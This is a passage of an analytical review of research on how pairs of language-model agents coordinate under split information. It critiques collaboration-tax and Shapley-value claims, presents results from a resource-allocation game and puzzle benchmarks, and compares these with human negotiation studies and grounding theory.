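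Some solo baselines don't allow this check. Wang and colleagues give their lone agent observations that the software has already merged perfectly, so the gap between that agent and a team includes any trouble with merging. *TeamGym* (2026), a benchmark for teams whose members hold different information, separates two other losses. Across eight models, the success rate drops by 22.9 percentage points in a comparison that isolates communication and by another 19.9 points in one that isolates retrieval, or finding the relevant information. Comparing a team with a lone model that is given all the relevant facts would combine the two losses.

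### Why the tax can be negative

Sun and colleagues prove that a pair of agents cannot beat an optimal lone solver. Their proof, like Tran and Kiela's, uses the fact that a solver with the whole problem $x$ could simulate the conversation by itself. If we average over the conversations the agents might have, we get a rule, $\pi_{\text{pair}}$, that assigns a probability to each answer for each $x$.

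Let $\pi^*$ be the rule with the highest expected score among all rules based on $x$. The pair's rule is one of those rules, so

$$\mathbb{E}[U(x,\pi^*(x))] \ge \mathbb{E}[U(x,\pi_{\text{pair}}(x))],$$

where $U$ is the score. If the solo score comes from $\pi^*$, the tax cannot be negative.

In practice, the solo score comes from a language model, which may be far from optimal. Suppose an optimal solver would score 1, the model scores 0.85 alone, and two copies score 0.90. The measured tax is −0.05, although the pair is 0.10 below the optimum. Sun and colleagues found negative taxes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on constraint puzzles. They explain that a model may behave differently alone and in a conversation, so its solo score is not an upper limit on the pair's score.

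Chance may also contribute. With 50 runs, the standard error can be as large as 0.07 for an average score and 0.10 for the difference between two averages. Averaging over the ten constraint puzzles reduces the latter to about 0.03 at most, so a tax slightly below zero does not necessarily mean that pairs are better.

Another possible reason is that a partner's messages give an agent repeated chances to check its work. Sun and colleagues try to compensate by letting the lone model review its answer once. Without that review, Sonnet's average solo score falls from 0.945 to 0.899, while GPT-5's hardly changes. But Sonnet's gain comes entirely from spatial tasks, so it does not explain the negative tax on constraint puzzles. A lower solo score makes the tax smaller, so the paper is wrong to say that dropping the review would, if anything, widen it.

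*GPTNT* (2026) reports a similar reversal in *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, a bomb-defusal video game in which one agent sees the bomb and the other has the manual. Gemini was the only model that did worse overall as a single agent with access to both than it did in pairs. The researchers suggest that the benefit of separate roles outweighed the drawback of having to pass information between them. They also tested single agents without the manual, to see whether the models already knew the game from training. Such knowledge would undermine any such comparison, because a fact that both agents have memorised is no longer private information.

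No pair can exceed the joint optimum in the Stanford game, however weak the models are alone, so using it avoids the problem of negative values.

### What "worse than the better member" means

A second proposition in the paper states that the tax is positive exactly when the pair does worse than its better member. Write $v_1$ and $v_2$ for the two solo scores and $v_{12}$ for the pair's score. By definition,

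$$\text{tax} = \max(v_1,v_2) - v_{12},$$

which is greater than zero exactly when $v_{12} < \max(v_1,v_2)$. That is the whole proof. In cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together, this is a failure of "max-superadditivity". The proposition gives the tax a second name and adds no evidence about why pairs lose points.

The phrase "better member" can also mislead. Here $v_1$ is what the first agent would score if it had the whole problem, but in the pair it has only part of the problem. Cooperative game theory normally defines a player's solo value as what the player can achieve with its own resources. By that definition, each agent's solo value would be its score with only its own part, and the problem is designed so that one part is not enough to find the answer. A pair can therefore have a positive tax and still score much higher than either agent could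 with its own part alone.

### Shares that fall even when the pair is perfect

Sun and colleagues also use the Shapley value, a method of dividing a group's result among its members. It averages what each member adds over every order in which they could join. In a pair, the first agent adds $v_1$ if it joins first and $v_{12}-v_2$ if it joins second, so its share is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(v_1 + v_{12} - v_2).$$

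The researchers tested three pairs of different models, each with either model speaking first, and found that every model's share was lower than its solo value. They take this as a sign that the stronger model contributes much less to the team than it could achieve alone. But subtracting $v_1$ from its share gives

$$\phi_1 - v_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(v_{12} - v_1 - v_2),$$

and the result for the second agent is identical. Since no score can exceed 1, both agents must "lose" whenever their solo values add up to more than 1, no matter how well they work together. This is the case for all three pairs, each of which includes the weak model GPT-4.1 nano:

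| Stronger model | Its solo value | GPT-4.1 nano's solo value | Sum | Pair's score, stronger model first / second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.869 | 0.352 | 1.221 | 0.731 / 0.732 |
| GPT-5 | 0.932 | 0.352 | 1.284 | 0.706 / 0.756 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.802 | 0.352 | 1.154 | 0.728 / 0.718 |

If Sonnet and GPT-4.1 nano had scored a perfect 1, their shares would have been 0.76 and 0.24, still below 0.869 and 0.352. Two models that are perfect both alone and together have no tax, yet each gets a share of only 0.5. The first requirement, that tasks be easy for a lone model, pushes every comparison towards this result, so the falling shares are not evidence about coordination.

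The paper also describes the solo values in this table in two conflicting ways. The appendix defines them as scores with full information, but the main text describes them as the average score of two copies of the same model. The numbers match the main text, since GPT-5 has a value of 0.932 here and Sonnet 0.869, while their solo scores with full information are 0.994 and 0.945. The table therefore shows that a mixed pair does worse than two copies of its stronger model, which is not the comparison used to define the tax.

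The shortfall is larger when measured against the full-information scores. When Sonnet speaks first, the pair falls 0.214 below Sonnet's solo score, compared with 0.138 below the value in the table. When GPT-5 speaks first, the gaps are 0.288 and 0.226. In these pairings, the pair still does worse than its stronger model would with all the facts.

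## How large the gap is, in model pairs and human pairs

Yao and colleagues ran 720 games of four rounds each, or 2,880 rounds. They paired each of three models with a copy of itself and with each of the other two, which made six pairings. Each pairing played ten games under each of twelve conditions, which combined three levels of the compatibility ratio with fixed or changing partners and fixed or changing projects. The researchers also swapped which agent spoke first.

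### Results in the Stanford game

Averaged over all pairings and ratios, the pairs reached a joint optimum in about 52% of rounds and overdrew in 15.7%. In the remaining third, they did not overdraw but earned less than the maximum. Each cell below gives the overdraw rate, efficiency and optimum rate, in that order, as percentages.

| Pair | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini with itself | 22.7 / 68.2 / 38.4 | 9.4 / 85.6 / 66.3 | 3.8 / 94.0 / 86.9 |
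| Sonnet 4.5 with itself | 30.0 / 63.7 / 27.5 | 14.4 / 79.4 / 53.1 | 6.3 / 91.1 / 79.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash with itself | 38.8 / 56.8 / 32.5 | 32.5 / 61.2 / 43.8 | 16.3 / 76.1 / 43.8 |
| Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 Mini | 10.6 / 79.8 / 34.4 | 5.0 / 89.7 / 66.3 | 1.3 / 97.9 / 91.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini with Qwen 3.5 Flash | 16.9 / 74.0 / 31.9 | 13.8 / 77.4 / 57.5 | 6.3 / 87.4 / 69.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash with Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4 / 63.8 / 21.9 | 16.9 / 74.1 / 43.1 | 7.5 / 85.1 / 52.5 |

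The last column is the easiest to interpret, because at a ratio of 1.0 neither agent has to give anything up. The gap there depends heavily on the models. Sonnet and GPT-5 Mini together missed the optimum in fewer than one round in ten, while two copies of Qwen missed it in more than half. In about 40% of rounds, the Qwen pairs bought compatible but inferior bundles, which earned 81% of the maximum on average. Overdraws made up less than half of their misses.

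Yao and colleagues ran two more models in self-play. At a ratio of 1.0, the optimum rate was 79.2% for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 35.8% for MiniMax M2.7. They tested no flagship models, so these results are weak evidence of how the strongest current systems would do.

At a ratio of 0.5, overdraws account for nearly all the differences in efficiency between pairings. The most efficient pairing is 23 points ahead of the least efficient, but without the overdrawn rounds, all six pairings achieve between 88% and 93% of the maximum.

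The optimum rate doesn't show whether the pairs were settling on fair, Pareto-optimal divisions that the score counts as misses, but the same figures help answer this. At a ratio of 0.5, rounds that missed the optimum without an overdraw earned between 77% and 86% of the maximum on average, depending on the pairing. In gen_012 and gen_062, the two scenarios worked through earlier, every Pareto-optimal outcome earns at least 89%. If the other two scenarios at this ratio are similar, many of these rounds were not Pareto-optimal, and both agents could have had a better deal.

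Pairs found the optimum at least once in 81.7% of games, and pairs that stayed together first reached it after 1.6 rounds on average. They also recovered well from overdraws, earning something in 83.3% of the rounds that followed one. Much of the gap therefore comes from inconsistent play.

Inconsistency is only part of the explanation. If each round had succeeded independently at the average rate for its pairing and ratio, about 10% of games would have had no optimal round. The actual share was nearly twice that. Failures therefore cluster in certain games, either because some scenarios are harder than others or because a pair that starts badly tends to continue badly.

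### Why mixed pairs score higher

Pairs of different models were more efficient on average than pairs of copies. Each model fills the same share of seats in both groups, so the comparison is not distorted by one group having stronger players. These are the averages over the three pairings of each type:

| Ratio | Pairs | Overdraw rate | Efficiency | Optimum rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Copies | 30.5% | 62.9% | 32.8% |
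| 0.5 | Mixed | 19.0% | 72.5% | 29.4% |
| 0.8 | Copies | 18.8% | 75.4% | 54.4% |
| 0.8 | Mixed | 11.9% | 80.4% | 55.6% |
| 1.0 | Copies | 8.8% | 87.1% | 70.0% |
| 1.0 | Mixed | 5.0% | 90.1% | 71.1% |

Mixing models reduces overdraws by more than a third at every ratio but hardly changes how often pairs reach the optimum. The clearest case is Sonnet paired with GPT-5 Mini. At a ratio of 0.5, this pair's efficiency is 79.8%, compared with 68.2% for two copies of GPT-5 Mini. Its overdraw rate is less than half as high, at 10.6% compared with 22.7%, so it loses fewer rounds. However, it reaches the optimum slightly less often, in 34.4% of rounds compared with 38.4%. Each figure is based on roughly 160 rounds, so chance could easily produce that four-point difference, but it is much less likely to explain the drop in overdraws.

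Yao and colleagues write that at a ratio of 0.5, every mixed pair does better than the stronger of its two models does in self-play. Their figures support this for two of the three pairs. The exception is Qwen with Sonnet, which scores 63.8% and effectively ties Sonnet's 63.7% in self-play.

They suggest that agents with different habits coordinate better when their goals conflict. This is plausible, since two copies of one model facing the same scarce resource may both claim it or both yield. The experiment does not test the idea directly. Sun and colleagues offer another possible explanation. On the spatial and relational tasks among their puzzles, mixed pairs asked each other specific questions more often than pairs of copies did.

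As the conflict of interests weakens, the individual models' ability matters more. At a ratio of 0.8, GPT-5 Mini does worse with Qwen than with a copy of itself (77.4% compared with 85.6%), and at 1.0 the gap is still nearly seven points. Only the pair of Sonnet and GPT-5 Mini beats both models' self-play results at every ratio.

### Keeping or changing partners

In half of the games, the software reset one agent's context after every round. The other agent remembered earlier rounds but was told it would face a different opponent each time. If pairs build up an understanding as they play, these resets should hurt their performance.

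The table shows optimum rates in self-play, first with the same partner throughout and then with resets.

| Model | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 43% / 35% | 69% / 64% | 90% / 84% | 67% / 61% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 25% / 30% | 48% / 59% | 81% / 78% | 51% / 56% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 40% / 25% | 54% / 34% | 38% / 50% | 44% / 36% |

GPT-5 Mini did better with a constant partner at every ratio. Sonnet did slightly worse with one on average, which Yao and colleagues connect to its longer conversations. Sonnet more often used all five of its messages, while the other two models often submitted a purchase before using all of theirs. A pair that discusses everything in each round has less need of a history from earlier rounds.

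Qwen gained a lot from keeping the same partner at the two lower ratios but lost 12 points at 1.0, where a shared history seems to have kept pairs repeating suboptimal purchases. After a round that was neither overdrawn nor optimal, Qwen pairs that stayed together repeated the same purchases in 31 of 51 cases, compared with 5 of 24 when one agent had lost its memory. The reset forced pairs to negotiate again, and they sometimes found a better allocation.

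These effects are not well established. Each cell is based on about 80 rounds, and rounds from the same game are not independent. For the averages in the last column, a difference of four points is about one standard error, so the gain for GPT-5 Mini and the loss for Sonnet could be noise. Yao and colleagues conclude that efficiency is "systematically higher" in pairs that stay together, but this holds for two of their three models. The exception is Sonnet, whose average efficiency was 77% with the same partner and 79% with resets.

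### Losses across 32 puzzles

Across the 11 models and 32 puzzles that Sun and colleagues tested, the collaboration tax averaged 28% of the solo score, but it varied widely between puzzle families.

| Family | Solo score | Pair's score | Tax | Average share of solo score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.426 | 0.322 | 44% |
| Relational | 0.897 | 0.697 | 0.200 | 24% |
| Constraint | 0.867 | 0.738 | 0.129 | 15% |

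The families come in this order for all 11 models. Sun and colleagues attribute this order to differences in what agents have to align. Agents need a common coordinate system in spatial puzzles, common names and categories in relational puzzles, and a common way of numbering and ordering things in constraint puzzles.

The scoring rules probably contribute as well. In most of the route-finding puzzles, a program counts the valid moves up to the first error, so misreading one coordinate near the start loses almost the whole score. Some constraint puzzles penalize errors much less. When agents have to put items in order, for example, the score depends on how many pairs of items are in the right order, and a random order earns 0.5 on average.

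The limit of 50 exchanges per conversation made little difference to the average loss. About 4% of completed conversations reached the limit, and they scored 0.242 on average, compared with 0.644 for those that ended by themselves. Leaving out the conversations that reached the limit reduces the average loss from 28.1% to 27.4%.

Sun and colleagues also report that the loss shrinks steadily as models become more capable. Their main evidence is a chart that sorts the models by average loss, which would produce a steady trend whatever the models' abilities were. The scores are better evidence. The tax is about 0.06 for GPT-5 and 0.08 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with an average of about 0.22 over all models, so these two strong models lose much less than most. Sonnet and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are also the two models whose tax on constraint puzzles was slightly negative. But more capable models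 do not always collaborate better, since Grok 3 mini outperformed Grok 3 in the maze study.

The mixed pairs in this study teamed GPT-4.1 nano with a stronger model, and every pair scored closer to two copies of the stronger model than to two copies of nano. Nano with Sonnet scored about 73% of the way from the nano pair's score to the Sonnet pair's. The figure was 61% or 70% with GPT-5, depending on which model spoke first, and just over 80% with DeepSeek.

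Results in the Stanford game are similar when the agents' interests do not clash. At a ratio of 1.0, Qwen paired with GPT-5 Mini reaches an efficiency 63% of the way from Qwen's self-play result to GPT-5 Mini's, and Qwen paired with Sonnet reaches one 60% of the way from Qwen's to Sonnet's. A strong partner can evidently make up for some of a weak one's shortcomings. Some mixed pairs in the Stanford game scored higher than two copies of their stronger member, but none in the puzzles did. Most of the advantage of mixing models in the Stanford game came from avoiding overdraws, and the puzzles have no equivalent of an overdraw caused by two competing claims.

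In *The Cost of Coordination*, pairs of ChatGPT-4o agents were also significantly less accurate than single agents at situation puzzles, which reward insight. Players question a host until they can explain an odd story. The researchers attribute 47% of the loss in accuracy to agents talking to each other instead of questioning the host. The other 53% remained after they controlled for the number and quality of questions, which they take as a sign that pairs had trouble putting the answers together. With twice as much time, both pairs and single agents asked more questions, but the ratio between the two groups' question counts stayed the same.

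### How human pairs compare

Pairs of people miss the best allocation too. For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 conversations in which pairs of online workers divided a small collection of books, hats and balls. The whole collection was worth 10 points to each person, but the two valued the items differently and saw only their own values. After chatting, each person recorded the agreed division. If the two records differed, or if there was no deal, both got zero.

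The human pairs reached an agreement in 80.1% of conversations, and 76.9% of those deals were Pareto-optimal, so about 62% of conversations ended in a Pareto-optimal deal. This rate can't be compared directly with the optimum rate of 52% in the Stanford game, because Pareto-optimality is a weaker standard and the task is different. But in almost a quarter of the human pairs' deals, another allocation would have made at least one person better off without making the other worse off, in a problem with at most seven items.

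Hua and colleagues sorted some of these conversations by how similar the two people's values were. In the 13 conversations with the most similar values, only 54% of pairs reached a deal, but every deal was Pareto-optimal. In 217 conversations that also included pairs with less similar values, 74% reached a deal, and about three-quarters of the deals were Pareto-optimal. When two people want the same things, almost any complete division is Pareto-optimal, because one person can gain only at the other's expense. But they risk getting no deal at all, much as the model pairs in the Stanford game lose most of their points to overdraws when their interests clash.

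Hua and colleagues then had four models from 2024 each play against a copy of itself on 44 of the hardest cases. They counted a failed negotiation as not Pareto-optimal.

| Pair | Agreement | Pareto-optimal | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 68% | 43% | 6.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 70% | 11.11 |
| o1 | 75% | 45% | 8.82 |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 41% | 7.14 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48% | 36% | 5.70 |

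The best division that was both Pareto-optimal and envy-free would have yielded 12.48 on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came within 11% of that, and human pairs got little more than half. Claude 3 Opus did worse than the human pairs on all three measures, and GPT-4o reached fewer agreements than they did, although Hua and colleagues write that all the models outperform humans.

People can probably do better than these human pairs did. Lewis and colleagues paid 15 cents per conversation and a 5-cent bonus for a maximal score, which gave people little reason to haggle. On the 44 hard cases, the human pairs stopped after 2.86 rounds of negotiation on average, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 7.07 and GPT-4o took 18.45.

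Lewis and colleagues also paired people with neural networks they had trained on the human conversations. A network trained only to imitate people reached a deal with its human partner 76.5% of the time, and 66.2% of those deals were Pareto-optimal. Adding training for reward and a planning procedure raised the Pareto-optimal share of deals to 82.4% but lowered the rate of reaching a deal to 57.2%. Because fewer conversations ended in a deal, the share of all conversations that ended in a Pareto-optimal deal fell slightly, from about 51% to 47%.

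In a better-paid comparison, Qian and colleagues recruited 216 people to play their three-player chip-trading game and paid them according to their gains. Language models and a specially written Bayesian agent then played from the same starting positions, always in groups of their own type. The Bayesian agent keeps a list of the values that other players might have. After each offer is accepted or rejected, it strikes out the values that do not fit the response and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. The table shows the share of the maximum joint gain that each type of group achieved.

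| Types of chip | Humans | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Bayesian agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 69% | 42% | 74% |
| 3 | 59% | 62% | 42% | 80% |
| 4 | 54% | 54% | 37% | 73% |

GPT-4o and the human players did about equally well, with no statistically significant differences between them. GPT-4o made cautious offers that other copies usually accepted, while people proposed more balanced trades and were refused more often. The Bayesian agents achieved the highest joint gain, even though their self-interested offers were often rejected.

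Their result shows that both people and GPT-4o missed gains they could have reached, at least in the games with three or four types of chip. Probably no one could have reached the full 100%, because players could not chat, each game allowed only nine proposals, and a trade could exchange only one colour for another. For the same reasons, the human score of 59% does not mean that people would do worse than the model pairs in the Stanford game, where agents can describe their needs in plain language.

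Human negotiators also miss joint gains. In *Social Perception in Negotiation* (1990), Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie found that most negotiators begin by assuming that the other side's interests are directly opposed to their own, and that those who correct this assumption early reach better deals. Some negotiators settle on terms that neither side wants, called "lose-lose" agreements. For example, two people might both prefer an early start date but agree on a later one because each thinks the other wants it. In a 1996 review of research, Thompson and Dennis Hrebec found lose-lose agreements in about a fifth of negotiations. Such an agreement resembles a missed optimum at a compatibility ratio of 1.0.

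No human pairs have played the Stanford game itself. Yao and colleagues list this as a limitation, although their software lets a person take part. A fair comparison with the models would need people to play alone as well as in pairs.

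## Missing information and common ground

The simplest explanation for the coordination gap is that each agent lacks facts the other has. If this were the whole cause, a pair that had exchanged those facts would do about as well as a single model that had them from the start.

### Why the game needs at least three messages

Yao and colleagues estimate how much the agents need to communicate using a scale from *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026). The scale is meant for games in which two players share a goal and one of them gives the answer. A game is level-$k$ interactive if the players can reach an expected score above some threshold by exchanging $k$ messages of limited length. At level 0 the answering player needs no help, and at level 1 a single message from its partner is enough. Suppose one player has to say whose picture contains more beads, and its partner doesn't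 know that this is the question. The player asks how many beads the partner can see and the partner replies with a number, which makes two messages, so the game is at level 2.

Yao and colleagues place their own game at level 3, for the disclosure, proposal and confirmation described earlier. They argue that the confirmation is necessary even when the agents' interests are fully compatible, because several plans may be optimal and not all combinations of them fit the supply. But a proposal already solves that problem by naming one plan. If the agent that receives the proposal follows it, the pair reaches the optimum after two messages. The third message, the confirmation, tells the proposer that its partner has understood the plan and means to follow it.

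### What pairs lose when they cannot talk

Yao and colleagues also had pairs of copies play without talking, though each agent still saw after each round what the other had bought. The silent pairs played 32 rounds for each combination of model, ratio and partner condition. In each cell below, the first percentage is for silent pairs and the second for pairs that could talk.

| Ratio | Overdraw rate | Efficiency | Optimum rate |
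|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78.2 / 30.5 | 18.0 / 63.2 | 7.5 / 33.0 |
| 0.8 | 67.0 / 18.8 | 29.0 / 75.3 | 18.8 / 54.7 |
| 1.0 | 38.5 / 8.8 | 56.8 / 87.2 | 39.7 / 70.2 |

Talking helps a great deal, even at a ratio of 1.0, where neither agent has to give anything up. Most of the gain comes from avoiding overdraws. On average, silent pairs that did not overdraw earned 83% of the maximum at a ratio of 0.5 and 92% at 1.0, compared with 91% and 96% for pairs that talked. If silent pairs had overdrawn as rarely as talking pairs and changed nothing else, they would have closed roughly nine-tenths of the efficiency gap at every ratio.

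This makes the result weaker evidence about missing facts than it first appears. An agent can prevent an overdraw by announcing what it is going to buy, without describing any projects. The silent runs show that conversation helps, but not which part of it helps.

Finding the optimum is a better test of whether partners convey facts to each other, and by this measure the benefit of talking varied by model. At a ratio of 1.0 with a constant partner, talking raised Sonnet's optimum rate from 22% to 81%, but Qwen's only from 31% to 38%. Chance could easily produce an increase as small as Qwen's. Silent pairs of GPT-5 Mini reached the optimum in 56% of these rounds, more often than Qwen pairs that could talk.

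Yao and colleagues also used a language model as a judge to label what happened in each round. In 55.7% of rounds, at least one agent volunteered concrete details of its projects, such as their requirements or rewards. The share was 53.0% in rounds that reached the optimum and 56.8% in overdrawn rounds, so disclosure was no more common when pairs succeeded. The label excludes details that an agent gave in answer to a direct question or had given earlier in the game. It is also somewhat unreliable, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.45 between the judge and human annotators (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

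### Pairs that see both project lists

Yao and colleagues tested this more directly by removing the private information. They put both project lists into each agent's prompt before the conversation began and ran 120 games, or 480 rounds, of Qwen 3.5 Flash with GPT-5 Mini. Each cell gives the percentages for this pairing's ordinary games and for these transparent ones.

| Ratio | Overdraw rate | Efficiency | Optimum rate |
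|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.9 / 11.3 | 74.0 / 81.3 | 31.9 / 27.5 |
| 0.8 | 13.8 / 8.1 | 77.4 / 84.1 | 57.5 / 58.1 |
| 1.0 | 6.3 / 5.0 | 87.4 / 90.6 | 69.4 / 64.4 |
| All | 12.3 / 8.1 | 79.6 / 85.3 | 52.9 / 50.0 |

Overdraws fell by a third and efficiency rose by nearly six points, so missing facts do hurt these pairs' performance. The optimum rate fell by about three points, which is within the range of chance, but it should have risen sharply if missing facts were the main obstacle. At a ratio of 1.0, the agents had nothing to find out and nothing to concede, yet they missed the optimum in more than a third of rounds, usually without an overdraw.

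Giving agents all the facts also changed how pairs failed. The share of rounds in which both agents requested the same amount of a resource and the pair missed the optimum fell from 5.0% to 1.7%. But pairs that had fallen short without an overdraw repeated the same purchases 46.7% of the time, up from 23.1%. Yao and colleagues suggest that agents with all the facts agree on a plan early and then fail to reconsider it.

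They conclude that the gap is "not reducible to information asymmetry". This is a reasonable reading, but the evidence comes from a single pairing. They chose it as the weakest mixed pair at a ratio of 0.5, with an efficiency of 74.0%, and so call the experiment a conservative test. But in their own results Qwen with Sonnet was weaker, at 63.8%, so they did not test full transparency on the pair with the most room to improve.

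It is also unclear whether the agents had full information. The paper says that the transparent games eliminated the difference in information entirely, but it also mentions a 12-game variant that "additionally exposed each agent's reward function". If the main runs left out the partner's rewards, the agents could not have computed the joint optimum from their prompts. The variant reached the optimum in 64.6% of rounds (31 of 48), which is promising, but the sample is very small.

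Finally, an agent that sees both lists still has to solve the joint problem correctly. One solo success per scenario does not prove that a model can do this reliably, so some of the remaining misses may be ordinary reasoning errors.

### Facts that never come up

In some other tasks, sharing the facts removes nearly the whole gap. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark based on a design that social psychologists use to study group decisions. Everyone in a group gets some common facts, which point to a wrong answer. Each member also gets facts that nobody else has, and combining these reveals the right answer.

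In one task, four agents choose between three places of refuge. The facts they all know make two of these look attractive. West City has hotels with supplies and lies across a bridge, while East Town has shelter and volunteers and lies beyond a tunnel. North Hill has only a school without much privacy, and a mudslide has blocked its walking trails. Each agent also knows one private fact. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge, and the second that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill. No private fact seems decisive alone, so an agent may see no reason to mention the one it knows.

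Li and colleagues ran 65 such tasks with 15 models, mostly in groups of four. The groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. On 18 of the tasks, the researchers then had the software add everything each agent knew to its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These agents could use the facts when given them, but had not shared them in their own discussions.

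Asking agents to share information was much less effective than forcing them to. On three tasks, telling groups of GPT-4.1 agents to share all information raised their score from 23.3% to 46.7%, but a single agent with all the facts scored 73.3%. Human groups also left facts unused on these tasks. They chose correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. *Consilience* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of earlier human experiments, which found that groups spend much more time discussing facts everyone has than facts only one member has.

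Two differences may explain why disclosure works so much better in HiddenBench than in the Stanford game. HiddenBench agents do not know that their facts differ, so they have little reason to ask, whereas agents in the Stanford game are told that the other party has its own projects. HiddenBench also has one right answer for the whole group, which each agent can find by itself once all the facts are shared. After disclosure, two agents in the Stanford game still have to pick the same plan out of several and make compatible purchases.

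### What a message has to contain

A pair can also exchange many messages that omit the facts they need. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) distinguishes three requirements: the messages must contain enough information for the decision (sufficiency), the sender must pick out the relevant facts (selection), and the recipient must use them correctly (utilisation).

A customer's order illustrates sufficiency. One agent knows which of two connectors the customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly estimates a 50% chance that the order and delivery match, whichever connector it knows about. The agents learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, however often they do so, but they could settle the question by naming the two connectors.

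Chu and Shen measure what such estimates leave out. Let $Y$ be the outcome, $S$ the information both agents share, $U$ their private facts and $P^*$ the exact probabilities they would report. The loss is

$$\Delta_P = H(Y \mid S, P^*) - H(Y \mid S, U),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains. For the connectors, the first term is one bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss, and the second is zero.

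In a fuller version, the product also had to meet the order's requirements for capacity and temperature. Combining the agents' probability estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60. Only 18 of the 64 possible combinations of order and product are compatible, so always answering "no" would be right about as often as combining the estimates. Both Qwen models in the study had reported their probabilities exactly, so the errors came from sending probabilities instead of specifications, not from mistakes by the sender.

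An agent in the Stanford game can lose information in a similar way if it states a conclusion without the facts behind it. In the first scenario above, the second agent can earn 10 points with either 3 gold and 3 stone or 4 gold and 6 wood. If it says only that it wants 4 gold and 6 wood, the first agent can't complete any of its projects with what is left, and it can't know that 3 gold and 3 stone would earn its partner just as much. If the first agent agrees, the pair earns 10 points instead of 20.

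Choosing what to send is harder when the sender doesn't know what its partner needs. Chu and Shen test this with a manual that lists a yes-or-no decision for each error code. One agent has the manual and the other knows which code has come up. If only the agent with the manual can send messages, it has to send enough to answer every possible question, and the bits needed grow in proportion to the number of entries. If the other agent asks first, a manual with 64 entries requires only six bits for the question and one for the reply. With a limit of 64 tokens, two Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly when the agent with the code asked first. When the software sent as much of the manual as would fit, they answered 74 correctly.

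Asking first does not always help. When the software compressed the manual to fit within the same limit, the Qwen model tested this way answered every case without asking a question. A small Gemma model did no better when it could ask, because it left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges.

A model can receive a complete message and still answer incorrectly. With a compressed manual of 1,024 entries, the larger Qwen model received the whole table but answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. It got all 25 right when the researchers raised its reasoning limit from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. All three models in this study are small by current standards, so stronger ones may make fewer of these errors.

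### Knowing that the other agent has understood

An agent may also receive the facts and misunderstand what they refer to. In one recorded round of the Stanford game, each agent insisted that the other had the rules wrong. The software names every agent's projects project_a, project_b and project_c, but project_c took 2 stone and earned 6 points for one agent, while it took 5 gold and 1 wood and earned 1 point for the other. Although the rules specify that the two lists differ, each agent treated its partner's accurate description as a mistake about a shared list and had learned nothing from it by the end.

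Yao and colleagues' judge labels such rounds "misaligned mental models", meaning that the agents hold incompatible beliefs about the rules, each other's needs or what is feasible. The judge applied this label to 38.8% of overdrawn rounds and 17.1% of optimal ones. In games between Qwen and GPT-5 Mini, the label's frequency fell from 37.5% to 1.0% when the prompt included both project lists. The lists may have helped partly by showing which projects belonged to whom.

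People normally prevent such confusion in conversation through grounding, which the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described in 1991 as the way speakers establish that they have understood each other well enough for their current purpose. After one person speaks, the other gives evidence of having understood, perhaps by answering, repeating what was said or acting on it. If the evidence is missing or looks wrong, the first speaker tries again. People need more evidence when more is at stake. A nod is enough for a remark about the weather, but someone taking down a phone number usually reads the digits back.

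The speakers' common ground is whatever they have established in this way. Both have to know the same facts, and each has to know that the other knows them. In the transparent games, agents still described their projects in 61.3% of rounds. That would make sense if an agent could see its partner's list but wasn't sure that its own list was visible to the partner.

### Four steps that failed conversations lack

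Sun and colleagues use this theory to explain why pairs fail at puzzles that a single model can solve. They had GPT-4o mini write free-text descriptions of what went wrong in 700 failed conversations, and a program sorted the descriptions into 16 groups by wording. The researchers then assigned each group to one of four steps based on Clark and Brennan's account, so the steps come partly from the theory and partly from the data.

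- **Grounded claims:** every fact an agent asserts can be traced to information that one of the two agents has stated.
- **Questions to the partner:** at least one agent asks the other for a specific fact.
- **A combined statement:** before the decisive proposal, an agent writes out the facts from both views and what follows from them.
- **Recomputation:** before the conversation ends, the agent that receives the proposal works through it again instead of just agreeing.

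A language model then checked every conversation for each step. Of the failed conversations, 87% lacked at least one step, 67% lacked at least two, and 22% lacked all four. Of the failures that lacked the combined statement or the recomputation, 67% lacked both, which makes sense because an agent can't easily check a plan that its partner never wrote out.

Some of these failures are simple. Two copies of GPT-4o mini took turns announcing clues to a logic puzzle, and over seven messages neither asked the other for a missing clue. They got 1 of 12 entries right. Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended a maze conversation after agreeing on only the first move. In another maze, one DeepSeek agent drew a combined map with a wall at row 3, column 4, declared the same square open a few lines later, and ended the conversation before its partner could check the route.

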